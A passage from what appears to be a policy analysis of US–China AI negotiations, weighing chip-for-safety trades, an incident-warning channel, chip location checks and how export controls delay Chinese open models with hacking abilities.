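The AI talks have not yet produced the concessions he fears. Washington eased the H200 rules in January, four months before the leaders agreed to hold talks. Since then it has published the distillation advisory shortly before one meeting and introduced the rental rule just before another. Concessions could still come at the Miami summit in December, where Trump may want something to announce.

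Some Chinese commentators expected little from the talks for the opposite reason. In July, Asia Times quoted Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, who predicted a few "toothless" clauses on risk and no American compromise on export controls. He was right about the controls and close to right about the clauses, since the incident channel has no public definition of an incident. Chen also thought Trump was seeking talks mainly to help his party in the November elections, but Bessent was still promoting the channel after the vote.

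Former US officials argue that talks would be useful even if China did not keep its word. Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, described the insight that talks give into China's AI work as a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint", Chow reported. Even a failed negotiation over which accidents to report would reveal which accidents worry Chinese officials. American analysts could also learn from which ministries China sent.

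Chu weakened her case with her remark about exploiting Chinese weaknesses, because Chinese officials can read it, and a delegation will say less if it expects the other side to use its admissions against it. Brookings and Tsinghua made more progress in their unofficial talks by exchanging memos on how AI systems fail. Government officials could do the same with accidents that are already public, so neither side would have to reveal a new weakness.

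Harding objects mainly to making concessions to get talks, while the benefits Chu describes come from holding them, so the two positions are easier to combine than they look. Washington can meet Chinese officials regularly without offering chips in return, and accept that some meetings will achieve nothing. The main drawbacks are the time officials spend and the danger that a friendly summit will make people think the problem is under control.

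### Trading chips for safety promises

A more ambitious idea is to sell China better chips in return for commitments on safety. Chinese companies want the chips, and some safety measures would cost them money. If Moonshot held back a powerful open model, it would lose customers to competitors, so Beijing might reasonably ask for compensation. The 2015 agreement on trade secrets also suggests that economic pressure can produce a Chinese promise, since Xi made it under the threat of sanctions.

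Suppose Washington licensed a chip faster than the H200. In return, Beijing would require its companies to test every model for hacking ability before release and withhold the weights of any that scored above an agreed level.

The United States could check part of this bargain, because CAISI could download and test each new open model and see within days whether its developer had broken the rule. But by then the model would be on computers all over the world and the chips would be in China. Beijing could abandon its promise in a month and still have chips that would work for years. A failed deal would leave the United States worse off than no deal, because the extra chips would also help Chinese companies develop the kind of model that the promise was supposed to restrain.

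Washington could reduce these risks by delivering the chips in small batches. Renting them out would be safer, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. The November rule could even help if Washington approved some rentals and made the licences depend on safety tests.

It would also have to offer something Beijing wanted. The H200 is a weak offer while China limits its own imports of the chip. Faster chips would be more attractive, but any administration would struggle to defend that offer at home after Rubio's remark and with several bills in Congress to restrict high-end sales further.

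| Safety promise | Cost to China | Whether to offer chips for it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of accidents | Low | No, because both sides already benefit |
| Exchanging designs for safe test environments | Low | No, for the same reason |
| Withholding open models with dangerous hacking skills | High for its companies | Perhaps, with rented chips and small steps |
| Limiting the size of training runs | Very high | No, because extra chips would make the limit easier to break |

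Trading chips for promises that require little of China could do lasting harm. If China received chips for agreeing to send warnings, it would have a reason to withhold the next warning until Washington made another concession. It could also suspend the warning channel whenever the US tightened chip controls, as it has cut off military contacts in past disputes. The channel needs to work when US–China relations are tense, because that is when an unexplained intrusion is most likely to look like an attack.

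The chip trade is therefore a poor way to improve safety at present. A penalty might work better for the costly promise in the third row. Washington could threaten to bar developers from the American market if they release a dangerous model without testing it. This would not give China any computing power, but Beijing would probably retaliate. The threat would be convincing only if American developers had to meet the same standard.

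### Where the two subjects meet

Even if negotiators handle chip access and AI safety separately, they may need some of the same equipment for both. A check that proves a chip's location by timing its replies could catch smugglers and help inspectors confirm that no chips had left a declared data centre.

A location check can prove that a chip is in Malaysia, but not that the customer using it is in Shenzhen. To enforce the rental rule, officials also need records of who rented which chips and for how long. The January rule already requires lists of remote users, and inspectors would want similar records under an agreement to limit training. Satellite images can't replace these records, because they start to show data centres reliably only at about 10,000 chips, and the rental limit is about 760.

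The Chinese government sees these tools very differently. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, an earlier chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden access. Under export controls, Americans check China's chips and China gets nothing in return. An agreement would have to give Chinese inspectors the same information about American data centres and let engineers from both countries examine the equipment. If Washington installed the devices in the United States first, it would be easier to argue that they are more than a tool for enforcing sanctions.

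Chip controls also affect how soon Chinese developers build models with dangerous hacking skills. With fewer chips, a company can train less and run fewer experiments, so its open models with these skills should appear later, giving everyone else more time to fix software. Suppose, for illustration, that organisations fix a fifth of their remaining vulnerable systems each month. About 33 percent would still be exposed after five months and 21 percent after seven, so a two-month delay would protect more than a third of the systems an attacker could otherwise have hit.

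Nobody knows how many months the controls add to the US lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 after five months despite the restrictions, but it might have arrived sooner without them. Anthropic argued in May that loopholes in the controls, together with distillation, could cut the gap to a few months. The benefit may also be temporary. Harding quotes analysts who expect Chinese AI companies to stop being short of computing power in 24 to 36 months.

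The controls may also have encouraged distillation. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies turned to it as Washington tightened its restrictions, because copying skills takes far fewer chips than developing them independently. The American agencies see distillation as a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, according to CyberScoop. Further limits on chips would do less to slow a company that gets much of its progress from distillation.

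Once a developer has published a model, chip controls have almost no effect on attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Britain's hardest test network cost about as much as 20 hours on one chip. A data centre can rent up to 760 H200s to Chinese customers without triggering the rule, and at that rate those chips could make about 900 such attempts a day. The controls can delay a dangerous model, but the delay protects a hospital only if software makers find the flaws in that time and the hospital installs the updates.
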